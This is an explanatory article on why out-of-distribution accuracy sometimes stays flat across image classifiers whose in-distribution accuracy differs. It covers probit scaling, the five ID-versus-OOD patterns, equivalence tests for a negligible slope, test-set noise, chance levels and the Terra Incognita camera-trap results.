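# When out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat: the "no transfer" pattern under distribution shift

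## What does it mean for out-of-distribution accuracy to stay flat?

In machine learning, "no transfer" is a pattern in test results where a group of classifiers differ widely in accuracy on data similar to what they learned from, but score about the same on data from another source. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into animal species. The examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital or one set of cameras. People then use the classifier on inputs from another source, where the equipment, lighting or mix of classes may differ. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model learned from and that of the data it is later used on.

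A model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on examples from the training source that were not used in training. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data from a different source. Whether a set of images is ID or OOD depends on what the model was trained on. For example, photographs from one camera are ID for a model trained on photographs from that camera, but OOD for a model trained on photographs from another.

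Pretraining complicates the meaning of "out-of-distribution" a little. Many image classifiers are first trained on a large general collection, usually ImageNet, which holds more than a million labelled photographs. Developers then fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. Data from outside that smaller dataset's distribution may therefore still resemble something the model saw in pretraining. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) still reserves the ID label for the task's own training data, which is the usual convention.

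### One dot per model

Flatness is a pattern across models, so a single model cannot show it. The standard way to look for it is the procedure of Miller and colleagues. They train many models on the same source, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimisation method. They test every model on held-out data from the training source (ID) and on data from the new source (OOD). They then plot each model as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that did equally well on both tests would lie on the diagonal, but most lie below it.

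Miller and colleagues also rescale both axes with the probit transform. An accuracy cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1, so a straight-line relation between two accuracies can hold only over a limited range. The probit transform removes these bounds. It is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, written Φ⁻¹, and it replaces an accuracy *a* with the value that has a share *a* of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2; accuracies below 50% become negative. The same gain in accuracy is therefore a larger step near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25 on the new scale, while going from 90% to 99% is a step of 1.04, even though the gain is one percentage point smaller. Miller and colleagues report that their trends are substantially more precise on this scale,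 or on the closely related logit scale, than on the untransformed one.

Whether a line looks flat depends on the scale of the axis. Suppose a set of models ranges from 97% to 99% accuracy on the new source. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100, the dots look level, but on the probit axis they climb clearly, from 1.88 to 2.33. The same thing happens near 0%, and a real example appears below.

### The rising line as the expectation

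Why should a flat pattern surprise anyone? Older theory gives no reason for surprise. The classical guarantees that Miller and colleagues review have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where *f* is a model, D the training distribution, D′ the new one, and *d* some measure of the distance between the two. When the distance is small, the two accuracies must be close. When it is large, the inequality only confines the dots to a wide band around the diagonal, and inside that band they may form a line, a cloud or a flat row.

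The measurements were far more orderly than the theory required. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to recent neural networks, and ran about 100,000 test evaluations. On many pairs of datasets, the dots fell almost exactly on a rising straight line after the probit transform. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains, with 1 being a perfect fit. R² was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by closely following the original procedure. It was 0.991 for 949 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested on pictures of the same classes from another source. The pattern also held on test sets that were not near-copies of the original. R² was 0.984 for satellite photographs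 from later years, even though OOD accuracy there meant accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, with an R² of 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

"Accuracy on the Line" reports that models' out-of-distribution accuracy often follows a line when plotted against their in-distribution accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 experiments varied model size and regularisation, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size. These changes moved models along the same line. If that held everywhere, a developer could ignore the new data source while building a model, since every gain in in-distribution accuracy would bring a predictable gain out of distribution.

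The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy did not hold everywhere, even in 2021. Results were widely scattered on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. They were also scattered on CIFAR-10 images with random Gaussian noise added, where R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Such scatter weakens the linear trend, but it doesn't mean that out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat.

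Later work still commonly finds the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy, but makes it much less reassuring. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, ID and OOD accuracy still correlate. Larger models do better on the disturbed images, but this gain accompanies their higher ID accuracy. After correcting for ID accuracy, the correlation between model size and OOD accuracy is negative (−0.358) in one family of models.

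A spurious feature predicts the label in the training source, but in the new source it either doesn't predict the label or predicts it in the opposite direction. A model that relies on such features should therefore do well on the training source and badly on the new one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, meaning that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. They think these datasets are flawed because they lack the kind of shift that lowers the accuracy of models that rely on spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a rising line can come from pooling unlike examples. Within widely used benchmarks,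 they identified coherent subsets, some containing more than half of the OOD data, in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. A rising line is therefore a reasonable first guess for a standard benchmark, but a poor one for a new source whose relation to the training source nobody has examined.

### Five patterns

The name "no transfer" comes from a large study of image classifiers, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and compared them on 172 pairs of training and new datasets. They found the rising line on only some of the pairs, and described four typical shapes. A fifth shape, the falling line, is possible in theory, but they reported never seeing it.

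The table below lists five invented models for each shape, with ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, in percent. There are ten equally common classes, so random guessing would score 10%.

| Pattern | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line (accuracy on the line) | 60 / 40 | 70 / 51 | 80 / 63 | 90 / 78 | 95 / 87 |
| Vertical line (underspecification) | 96 / 55 | 96 / 88 | 97 / 71 | 97 / 62 | 96 / 79 |
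| Horizontal line (no transfer) | 60 / 11 | 70 / 10 | 80 / 12 | 90 / 11 | 95 / 10 |
| Shapeless cloud | 60 / 48 | 70 / 22 | 80 / 57 | 90 / 31 | 95 / 44 |
| Falling line (inverse pattern) | 60 / 70 | 70 / 64 | 80 / 55 | 90 / 43 | 95 / 35 |

In the first row, every model's OOD accuracy is half a probit unit below its ID accuracy, apart from rounding. The gap shrinks from 20 to 8 percentage points, but the five dots form a straight line with a slope of 1 on the probit scale.

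The vertical line is called underspecification because good performance on the training source does not determine which of many possible solutions training will reach. Several features may each be enough to label the training data, but only some of them remain reliable elsewhere. In most of the cases that Wenzel and colleagues saw, ID accuracy was close to 100%. They rejected the explanation that the ID test was too easy to separate the good networks from the bad, because the same networks should then have come out ahead on every new dataset, and the order looked largely random.

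Wenzel and colleagues describe a "horizontal line close to zero accuracy" and interpret it as no transfer of information from the training dataset to the new one. They report this pattern for only one of their ten tasks, a set of camera-trap locations called Terra Incognita. The other Terra Incognita plots are shapeless clouds of points.

A cloud is easy to confuse with a flat line, because in both cases ID accuracy is useless as a guide to OOD accuracy. They differ in how much the choice of model matters. In the horizontal row of the table, no other model does noticeably better than Model E on the new source, whereas in the cloud, Model C is 13 points more accurate than Model E.

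The falling line requires a feature that helps in one source and misleads in the other. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) describe the simplest case. Two classes of object appear against two kinds of background, and the new source swaps the backgrounds. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the training source and the worse it does on the new one. They also found falling lines in real data, on Camelyon17 and, to differing extents, on four of five other datasets.

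Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately produced an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had tied the label to the geographic region and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The relation was inverse among models that fitted the noisy training labels perfectly. It was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker among models that had not fitted all the noise. The direction of the line can therefore depend on how far the training went as well as on the two sources.

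Teney and colleagues explain each shape by the severity of the shift. They take a rising line to mean a mild shift and a horizontal line a severe one, with the vertical, shapeless and falling patterns in between, though they call this ordering "rather informal". Their explanation is plausible, but the table above contains only the shapes. We can only infer from a flat row of dots that the shift is severe, or that no information has transferred from one source to the other.

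### Constant and low are separate claims

In the original description of no transfer, OOD accuracy is both very low and nearly constant across models whose ID accuracy differs. Either property can occur without the other, and the results of Wenzel and colleagues contain clear examples of accuracy that is low but not constant.

On RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, OOD accuracy is very low but still rises with ID accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues report average results for nine network architectures. ID accuracy runs from 1.7% to 12.5% and OOD accuracy from 1.5% to 9.5%, and the architectures come in exactly the same order on both tests. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100, a reader could easily mistake the nine averages for a horizontal line close to zero, but on the probit scale the ID values span 0.97 units and the OOD values 0.86. DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches,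 paintings and clip art, is a milder case. OOD accuracy there averages between 21% and 30%, and Wenzel and colleagues see a clear relation to ID accuracy in every one of its dataset pairs.

"Low" accuracy also has to be judged against the chance level rather than zero. The chance level is the accuracy of a model that ignores the input, either by guessing or by always naming the most common class. With two equally common classes, it is 50%. Models that scored close to zero on such a task would have learned a great deal about the new source, since reversing their answers would make nearly all of them correct. With a thousand equally common classes, the chance level is 0.1%, so an accuracy of 5% is fifty times the chance level. If one class makes up 60% of the new data, a model can reach 60% by always naming that class.

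Once the chance level is in view, a flat pattern can mean quite different things depending on its height:

- **Flat at chance.** Every model scores about what it would score without looking at the input, as in the horizontal row of the table. Whatever separates the 95% model from the 60% model on the training source is worth nothing on the new one, and neither is what the two have in common. Only in this case does the phrase "no transfer" fit in its literal sense.
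- **Flat at a middling level.** With the same ten classes, suppose all five models score about 45%. They have plainly carried something over, from the training source or from pretraining, and have carried over the same amount. What fails to transfer is the *extra* ID accuracy of the better models.
- **Flat near the ceiling.** All five models score about 98%. The new data are easy, every model copes, and there was hardly any room for a better model to show it. Nothing has failed here, although a line fitted through the dots might have the same slope as in the other two cases.

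Terra Incognita shows why we need to state the level at which accuracy stays flat. Its nine architectures average between 26% and 36% on new locations, against 81% to 87% on the location they learned from. Whether 26% to 36% is chance or a middling level depends on how common the most common animal is at each location, which can't be worked out from the averages alone.

### Negative transfer and large drops

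"Negative transfer" is a claim about harm rather than a stronger degree of no transfer. Teney and colleagues describe it as a phenomenon in which "improving performance in one domain hurts in others", and they relate it to the falling line. Another common usage compares against a model that never trained on the first source. If such a model scores 40% on the new data, and training on the first source brings it down to 30%, the transfer was negative by 10 points. A flat pattern implies neither kind of harm. OOD accuracy stays roughly the same as models improve, which rules out the first kind. The pattern can't rule out the second, because the scatter plot doesn't include a model that never trained on the first source, and all the models in the flat row might score below it.

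A large drop in accuracy from one source to the other is probably what people most often mistake for a failure to transfer. Office-Home is a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, from clip art to photographs. In averages reported by Wenzel and colleagues, a network called DeiT gets 87% right in the style it learned from and 66% in the others, while an older design, DenseNet169, gets 79% and 50%. Both lose more than 20 points, but DeiT's lead grows from nearly 8 points in the original style to more than 15 in the others, and Wenzel and colleagues find a clear relation between the two accuracies in all the Office-Home pairs. On a plot of one accuracy against the other, the drop is how far a network's dot lies below the diagonal, while flatness refers to the slope of the line through all the dots, which can be steep even when the line is far below the diagonal.

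When OOD accuracy is flat, models with higher in-distribution accuracy show larger drops. In the horizontal row of the table, Model A falls 49 points, from 60% to 11%, and Model E falls 85 points, from 95% to 10%. Model E's drop is larger because it started higher, since all five models end up with about the same OOD accuracy. A finding that stronger models "suffer more" under a shift is therefore compatible with a flat line, and the OOD accuracies themselves are needed to tell whether the stronger models did any worse.

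## How can a flat pattern be told from noise, scatter or a hidden trend?

So far, researchers have recognised flat patterns by eye. Wenzel and colleagues describe their four patterns from scatter plots and give no numerical threshold for calling a pattern flat. They compute Spearman's rank correlation for each of their 172 dataset pairs. It is 1 if the models come in the same order on both tests, −1 if the order reverses, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They chose it over the ordinary correlation because some of their trends are not straight lines. It works well for finding which measurements predict OOD accuracy, which is their purpose, but it can't identify a flat line.

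R² has the same weakness, since neither measure depends on how large the differences in OOD accuracy are. The next table shows the effect of this for the invented models used earlier to illustrate the patterns, with five models per pattern. The quantities in the last three columns do separate the patterns.

| Pattern | R² | Rank correlation | Slope (95% confidence interval) | Spread around the line | ID range |
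|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.33 (1.12 to 1.55) | 1.9 points | 35 points |
| Vertical line | 0.10 | −0.29 | −7.5 (−49 to 34) | 14.4 points | 1 point |
| Horizontal line | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) | 1.0 point | 35 points |
| Shapeless cloud | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.01 (−1.79 to 1.77) | 16.1 points | 35 points |

R² and rank correlation are nearly the same for the horizontal line and the cloud. R² can also be high when OOD accuracy is almost flat. If OOD accuracy rises linearly from 30.0% to 30.5% while ID accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, R² is 1, although the best model is only half a percentage point better than the worst on the new source.

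### Slope, spread and range

A flat pattern needs a slope close to zero, a small spread and a wide range. The slope is the change in OOD accuracy, in points, associated with one extra point of ID accuracy, and its confidence interval gives the slopes compatible with the data. The spread is the typical vertical distance of a dot from the fitted line, measured as a standard deviation. The range is the difference between the lowest and highest ID accuracy among the models.

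The three quantities are connected. If *s* is the spread and *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are the ID accuracies, with mean *x̄*, the standard error of the slope is

SE = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Wide scatter and a narrow range both make the slope uncertain. The vertical row of the table has both, so its data are compatible with almost any slope.

A narrow range of ID accuracy can also result from how the ID test set was built. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, and an early version of the wildlife dataset iWildCam split the images at random, so near-identical frames from one burst could land in both the training set and the ID test set. When Miller and colleagues tested pretrained models on this version, almost all had high ID accuracy, and the plotted points formed a nearly vertical line. They think the similar images could explain this. A later version splits the images by date and shows a much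 clearer relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

A wide range isn't always informative either. Wenzel and colleagues advise readers to focus on the dense regions of their plots, because the networks outside them typically had unsuitable training settings and never converged. A few of these failed networks at the left end can make a row of dots look long even when the properly trained models span only a few percentage points.

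### Testing whether the slope is negligible

An ordinary significance test rejects the hypothesis that the slope is zero if the observed slope would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. Failing to reject it doesn't show that the slope is zero. Campbell (2020) points out in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression* that a non-significant result can simply come from having too little data. For example, the slope of the cloud in the table is not significantly different from zero, but its confidence interval also includes 1.33, the slope of the rising line.

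An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The researcher first fixes a margin Δ, the size at which a slope would begin to matter. The hypothesis to reject is now that the true slope is at least Δ in one direction or the other. If *b* is the fitted slope and *n* the number of models, the test consists of two one-sided t-tests with n − 2 degrees of freedom:

t₁ = (b + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (Δ − b) / SE.

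Both test statistics must exceed the critical value. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope to lie between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

With Δ = 0.1, a slope counts as negligible if ten extra points of ID accuracy change OOD accuracy by less than one point. For the horizontal row, t₁ (2.8) and t₂ (3.2) both exceed the critical value of 2.35, so the slope is negligible by this test. Its 90% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.07, which lies within ±0.1. The cloud fails the test because its interval runs from −1.33 to 1.31.

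Campbell warns that a claim of equivalence means little if the margin is too wide, and that equivalence is very hard to establish if the margin is too narrow. With Δ = 0.05, even the horizontal row would fail, because five models are too few to estimate the slope that precisely. Setting the margin from the data under test, for example at half the observed standard deviation, invalidates the test.

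To test whether animal populations were stable, Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, chose a margin whose practical meaning readers can judge. Their stricter margin is a slope of ±0.0346 in the logarithm of population size per year, at which a population takes 20 years to halve or double. Only one of four amphibian populations gave significant evidence of no trend. For classifiers, the margin could similarly be the smallest gain in OOD accuracy that would justify training a better model.

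The slope should stay in its original units. Campbell mainly discusses the standardised slope, which expresses both variables in standard deviations. Standardising helps with psychological questionnaires whose units mean little, but with a single predictor the standardised slope equals the correlation, which is near zero for a cloud of points as well as for a flat pattern. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) introduces a related test for whether R² is negligibly small, but a cloud with enough points would pass that test too.

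A large enough cloud of scattered models would also pass the equivalence test on the slope in original units. With 1,000 models scattered like the five in the table, the slope's 90% interval would shrink to within ±0.08. The average gain from higher ID accuracy would then be negligible, but two models with the same ID accuracy could still differ by 30 points on the new source. Ruling out a cloud therefore requires checking the spread, since the equivalence test only rules out a trend.

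The averages for the nine architectures on Terra Incognita show why the calculation is worth doing. Wenzel and colleagues did not fit a line to them, but a least-squares fit has a slope of 1.1 on the ordinary scale, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.9. The spread is 1.9 points, and ID accuracy covers only 6 points. The averages therefore rise about as steeply as ID accuracy.

The averages don't refute the flat pattern in any single plot. Each one covers 12 pairs of locations, and a few pairs with a rising trend could make the average rise while the others stay flat. But the averages aren't evidence of flatness either. In general, each pair needs its own fit, because pooling the points from a hard pair and an easy pair can suggest a clear line that exists in neither, as Wenzel and colleagues explain.

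### How much of the spread is sampling noise?

A test set is a sample, so a model's measured accuracy differs somewhat from its true accuracy on the new source. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* independent test images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 30% accuracy on 2,000 images, that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 2,000), or about 1.0 percentage point. Many test sets are about this size, including CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which Miller and colleagues used to test their models.

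An OOD spread of 1 point on such a test set may therefore reflect no real difference between the models. If nine models all had a true accuracy of 30%, and each were tested on a separate fresh set of 2,000 images, the best would beat the worst by about 3 points on average. Someone looking only at the scores could easily mistake this for a real ranking. The same noise can also hide a real difference of a point or two, so a small spread shows only that the models are similar to within the precision of the test.

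All models are usually tested on the same images. If the test set contains many hard images, every model scores lower, so much of the noise shifts all the scores together without changing the differences between them. Comparing the models image by image removes this shared noise. For two models, let *b* be the share of images that only the first gets right, and *c* the share that only the second gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n), and images that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the numerator.

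Suppose one model scores 30% and another 32% on the same 2,000 images. If we treat the scores as coming from two separate samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points and could easily be chance. But if the models disagree on only 200 images, with the better one right on 120 of them and the other right on 80, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and the same difference is nearly three standard errors from zero. Overlapping error bars on a scatter plot are therefore poor evidence that models perform equally. The 95% interval that Miller and colleagues draw around each dot shows how precisely the test measures that one model, not the difference between two.

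All these formulas assume independent images. Ten photographs of the same deer, taken seconds apart, are closer to one test than to ten. If images come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between a model's successes within a group is ρ, then n images count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With bursts of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 images count as about 364, and the standard error at 30% accuracy rises from 1.0 to 2.4 points. If the model gets either every image in a burst right or every one wrong, they count as 200, and the standard error is 3.2 points. Medical images have the same problem on a larger scale. The 85,054 test patches from the new hospital in Camelyon17 come from only ten slides.

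Miller and colleagues simulated this effect with pictures of aeroplanes and cats. They kept only *k* images of each class from the test sets and added altered copies of those images to bring each set back to 10,000. The line relating ID to OOD accuracy fitted very poorly with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or 500. They contrast an R² of 0.94 with one of 0.66. The models had not changed, so the additional scatter came from the test sets alone. Doing the same to the training set had much less effect, and R² was still 0.89 with two original images per class. A test set of near-duplicates can therefore scatter points that would otherwise lie close to a line, even if it contains thousands of images.

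A bootstrap accounts for both shared images and near-duplicates. The researcher draws whole bursts or slides at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original test set, then recalculates every model's OOD accuracy on that same sample and refits the line. After a thousand repetitions, the variation in the slope shows how much of its uncertainty comes from the choice of test images. The bootstrap doesn't measure variation from the randomness of training, which requires training the same configuration several times. Wenzel and colleagues skipped such repeats because they required too much compute, so their plots don't show how far a point would move if they retrained the same network.

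Noise in ID accuracy, by contrast, biases the slope towards zero. Suppose the true ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point around 90%, and the ID test also has 2,000 images. Independent sampling noise would then shrink the fitted slope by about 30%. The trend can therefore look flatter than it is when models have similar ID accuracies, but the bias is negligible when those accuracies span 35 points.

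### Trends that an ordinary axis hides

RxRx1 has already shown that a trend near 0% can look flat on an ordinary axis. To see how much such an axis can hide, take a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −3.5 on the probit scale. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the probit value is 0.84, and subtracting 3.5 gives −2.66, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 0.4%. The other values follow in the same way:

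| ID accuracy | ID, probit scale | OOD, probit scale | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | −2.66 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 1.28 | −2.22 | 1.3% |
| 95% | 1.64 | −1.86 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 2.33 | −1.17 | 12.0% |

As ID accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the number of correct answers on 2,000 OOD test images goes from about 8 to about 64, far more than noise can explain. That is a rise of less than 3 percentage points, so on an ordinary axis most people would see a horizontal line close to zero. Extending the trend as a straight line on probit axes to 99% ID accuracy gives 12% OOD accuracy, so a developer who gave up on the new source at 95% would have missed most of the gain.

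The probit axis also stretches the noise at very low accuracies. Eight correct answers out of 2,000 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 0.2% and 0.8%, a range that covers half a unit on the probit scale. The whole rise from 80% to 95% ID accuracy covers only 0.8 units. Miller and colleagues left out models below 10% ID accuracy on one satellite dataset for a similar reason.

The choice of axis matters much less when accuracy isn't close to 0% or 100%. On ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.98 on ordinary axes and 1.0 on probit axes. The line through the nine Terra Incognita averages, where OOD accuracy is around 30%, has a slope of 1.1 on ordinary axes and about 0.8 on probit axes. If the points are level at 30% on an ordinary axis, the scale of the OOD axis can't be the reason.

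The right scale depends on the purpose. The probit slope is better for finding out whether anything carries over from one source to the other, because a rise from 0.4% to 3.2% is an eightfold increase in correct answers. But all the models in that range are useless to someone choosing one to use today.

### Chance level and choice of metric

The most useful chance level for judging the height of a flat line is the score of a constant answer on the same OOD test set. That answer can be the most common class in either the new source or the training source, and the two can score very differently. If half the training photographs are empty but only 5% of the new ones are, a model that always answers "no animal" will score 5%, no matter how common any one species is in the new photographs. The comparison should also be paired, since the constant answer and the model are scored on the same images.

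Models can match the chance level without ignoring the input, so a researcher should also count how often they predict each class. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) predicted incomes in different US states and found that many models gave the same answer for everybody, so their accuracy was exactly that class's share of the data. These models clustered at a single point in the plot and raised R² without improving any prediction. But in one experiment, a horizontal line appeared at a height that matched neither class's share, so a flat line can also have causes other than constant answers.

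Accuracy can stay flat while other metrics change. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. Suppose that 10 of 100 new images show a tumour. A model that never reports a tumour has an accuracy of 90% and a macro F1 of 0.47. A second model that finds five of the tumours and raises five false alarms also has an accuracy of 90%, but its macro F1 is 0.72.

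Macro F1 can also stay nearly flat while accuracy rises. With a hundred species, raising the F1 score of the most common species from 0.6 to 0.9 increases macro F1 by only 0.003 if the other scores stay the same, even though accuracy may rise by many points. Macro F1 is also harder to measure precisely. Miller and colleagues used it for iWildCam and got wide error bars, partly because many species had ten or fewer images in the test set. If macro F1 looks flat there, the measurements may be too imprecise to show a trend.

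For two classes, a third metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. Suppose a new scanner darkens every image and pushes all scores above the cut-off for "tumour". Every model then classifies every image as a tumour, which gives an accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced test set. Their AUCs may still range from 0.60 to 0.95, in which case a good deal has transferred despite the flat accuracy, and the better models only need a new cut-off. If AUC is also flat at 0.5, the case for "no transfer" is much stronger.

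### A procedure for checking flatness

1. Before looking at any OOD results, choose the metric and the margin for the slope. State the margin as a consequence, for example "ten more points of ID accuracy bring less than one point of OOD accuracy".
2. Remove near-duplicates between the training set and the ID test set. Group the OOD images by burst, camera, slide or patient.
3. Plot one pair of sources at a time, on ordinary and on probit axes. Drop networks that failed to train, and report the ID range of the rest. If it is only a few points, stop, because the data can't show flatness.
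4. Fit the line on both scales, and report the slope with its 90% interval and the spread in points. The interval treats the models as independent, so many reruns of one architecture make it too narrow.
5. Use a bootstrap over whole groups of images to estimate how much of the spread is noise, and compare individual models image by image.
6. Compare the height of the line with both constant answers, count the classes that each model predicts, and repeat the fit with macro F1 or AUC.
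7. Call the pattern flat if the interval lies inside the margin and the spread is either no larger than the noise or too small to matter. If the interval lies inside the margin but the spread is large, the pattern is a cloud. If the interval lies wholly outside the margin, there is a trend. If it crosses the margin, the result is undecided, and more models, a wider ID range or a larger test set may settle it.

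## Does a change of place or region produce the pattern?

A change of place or region sometimes seems to produce the pattern, but most published cases show something else. Wenzel and colleagues reported horizontal lines for networks trained to recognise animals at one camera location and tested at another. In the same study, a larger collection of wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras gave a rising line, as did satellite images. Census and traffic data from different regions mostly give scatter.

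### Ten tasks and 172 pairs

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, the usual workflow in applied image recognition. They grouped 36 existing datasets into ten tasks, so that the datasets within a task share classes but come from different sources. In six of the tasks, they fine-tuned on each dataset and tested on all the others in the same task. The other four tasks come from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts that provides one ID and one OOD test set per task.

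| Task | What differs between the sources | Pairs | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIRO (simulated car interiors) | Car model | 90 | Almost always vertical |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 30 | Rising |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 12 | Rising |
| PACS | Style of picture | 12 | Rising or vertical |
| VLCS | Photograph collection | 12 | Rising or vertical |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 12 | Horizontal or cloud |
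| iWildCam | Camera location | 1 | Rising |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Mainly the year | 1 | Rising |
| RxRx1 | Batch of experiments | 1 | Rising |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1 | Vertical |

The 172 pairs are a poor guide to how common each pattern is in practice, since more than half involve simulated car interiors. Only 14 involve a change of place outdoors, and 12 of those come from Terra Incognita.

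Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned nine architectures: three convolutional networks, three transformers, and three designs built mainly from fully connected layers. They trained each with two learning rates, for 10 or 100 passes through the data, and with three ways of altering the training images. They trained either the whole network or only its last layer, on either the full dataset or a sample of 10 or 100 images per class.

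Their scatter plots show only a small part of the more than 31,000 networks. For readability, they included only networks trained on the full dataset with all weights free to change, which leaves 9 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 networks per plot.

### Four camera locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes photographs when something moves in front of it. Wenzel and colleagues used a version of Terra Incognita with camera-trap photographs from four locations, numbered 38, 43, 46 and 100. They fine-tuned models on each location in turn and tested them on the other three, which gives 12 pairs. Every pair produced either a horizontal line or a shapeless cloud, but they don't say how many produced each.

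Miller and colleagues note that the angle, lighting and background all change between camera traps. The mix of species can change too, and this alone can cause a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a network recognises 95% of rabbits and 20% of coyotes at every location. Where 80% of the photographs show rabbits and the rest show coyotes, its accuracy is 80%. Where the proportions are reversed, its accuracy is 35%.

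*Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that the cameras don't move, so different animals appear against the same background, and concludes that the background carries no information about the species. That conclusion is reasonable for a network trained on photographs from only one location, as in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment. It is less convincing when the photographs come from several locations, because the background then reveals the location, and some species may be much more common at one location than at another.

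A large drop in accuracy does not by itself explain the flat lines. Averaged over the nine architectures, accuracy falls from 83% at the training location to 30% at the others, a loss of 64% of the original accuracy. On DomainNet, the same architectures fall from 62% to 25%, a loss of 60%, yet every pair there shows a clear relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues made a similar comparison across all their tasks and were surprised to find that difficulty, measured by the relative loss of accuracy, had little bearing on how well ID measures predicted OOD error. If a severe shift explains the flat lines, as Teney and colleagues suggest, then "severe" must mean something other than a large drop in accuracy.

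A common way of classifying shifts doesn't separate Terra Incognita from the rising tasks either. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes diversity shift, where the new source has features that the training source lacks, from correlation shift, where the same features go with different labels. It classifies Terra Incognita as mainly diversity shift, along with the rising tasks Office-Home and PACS.

### How strong is the evidence for flatness?

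The 12 plots are not fully independent, because each network appears in three of them, once for each location it had not seen, with the same ID accuracy each time. The evidence therefore comes from four cameras and four groups of 108 networks. An oddity of one camera, such as a very common species or a bad viewing angle, would affect all six plots in which that camera is the training or test location.

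Wenzel and colleagues judged the shapes by eye and published no slopes to check them against. They reported only average correlations, saying that a table with 172 rows would not be informative. Networks that never converged may also stretch some of the rows of points.

The flat pattern may also depend on which networks were plotted. Networks trained on 10 or 100 images per class would probably have had lower ID accuracy and extended the plots to the left. The case for flatness would be much stronger if their OOD accuracy matched that of the other networks. If it were lower, the horizontal line would be the upper end of a rising curve.

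Two remarks by Wenzel and colleagues make it unlikely that OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita is unrelated to ID accuracy. They report that OOD accuracy there correlates strongly with calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its actual success rate, and that ID classification error is the best predictor among the ID measures in every task. If both hold for Terra Incognita, ID accuracy must correlate with OOD accuracy there at least as strongly as calibration does. These correlations don't directly contradict the plots, because they include networks with only the last layer fine-tuned, which the plots leave out.

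The published averages support the same conclusion. A line through the nine architectures' averages has a slope of 1.1 on Terra Incognita (R² = 0.61) and 1.3 on iWildCam (R² = 0.60), which Wenzel and colleagues list as a clear rising case. Nine averages are a crude summary, but these numbers alone give no reason to call one dataset flat and the other rising.

### Satellite images and a second set of camera traps

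On the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along one of the most regular lines in the literature, with an R² of 0.984 in Miller and colleagues' results. In Wenzel and colleagues' averages, the nine architectures score between 44% and 53% on the ID test and between 38% and 46% on the OOD test, and their ranking is the same on both except for one swap between neighbours.

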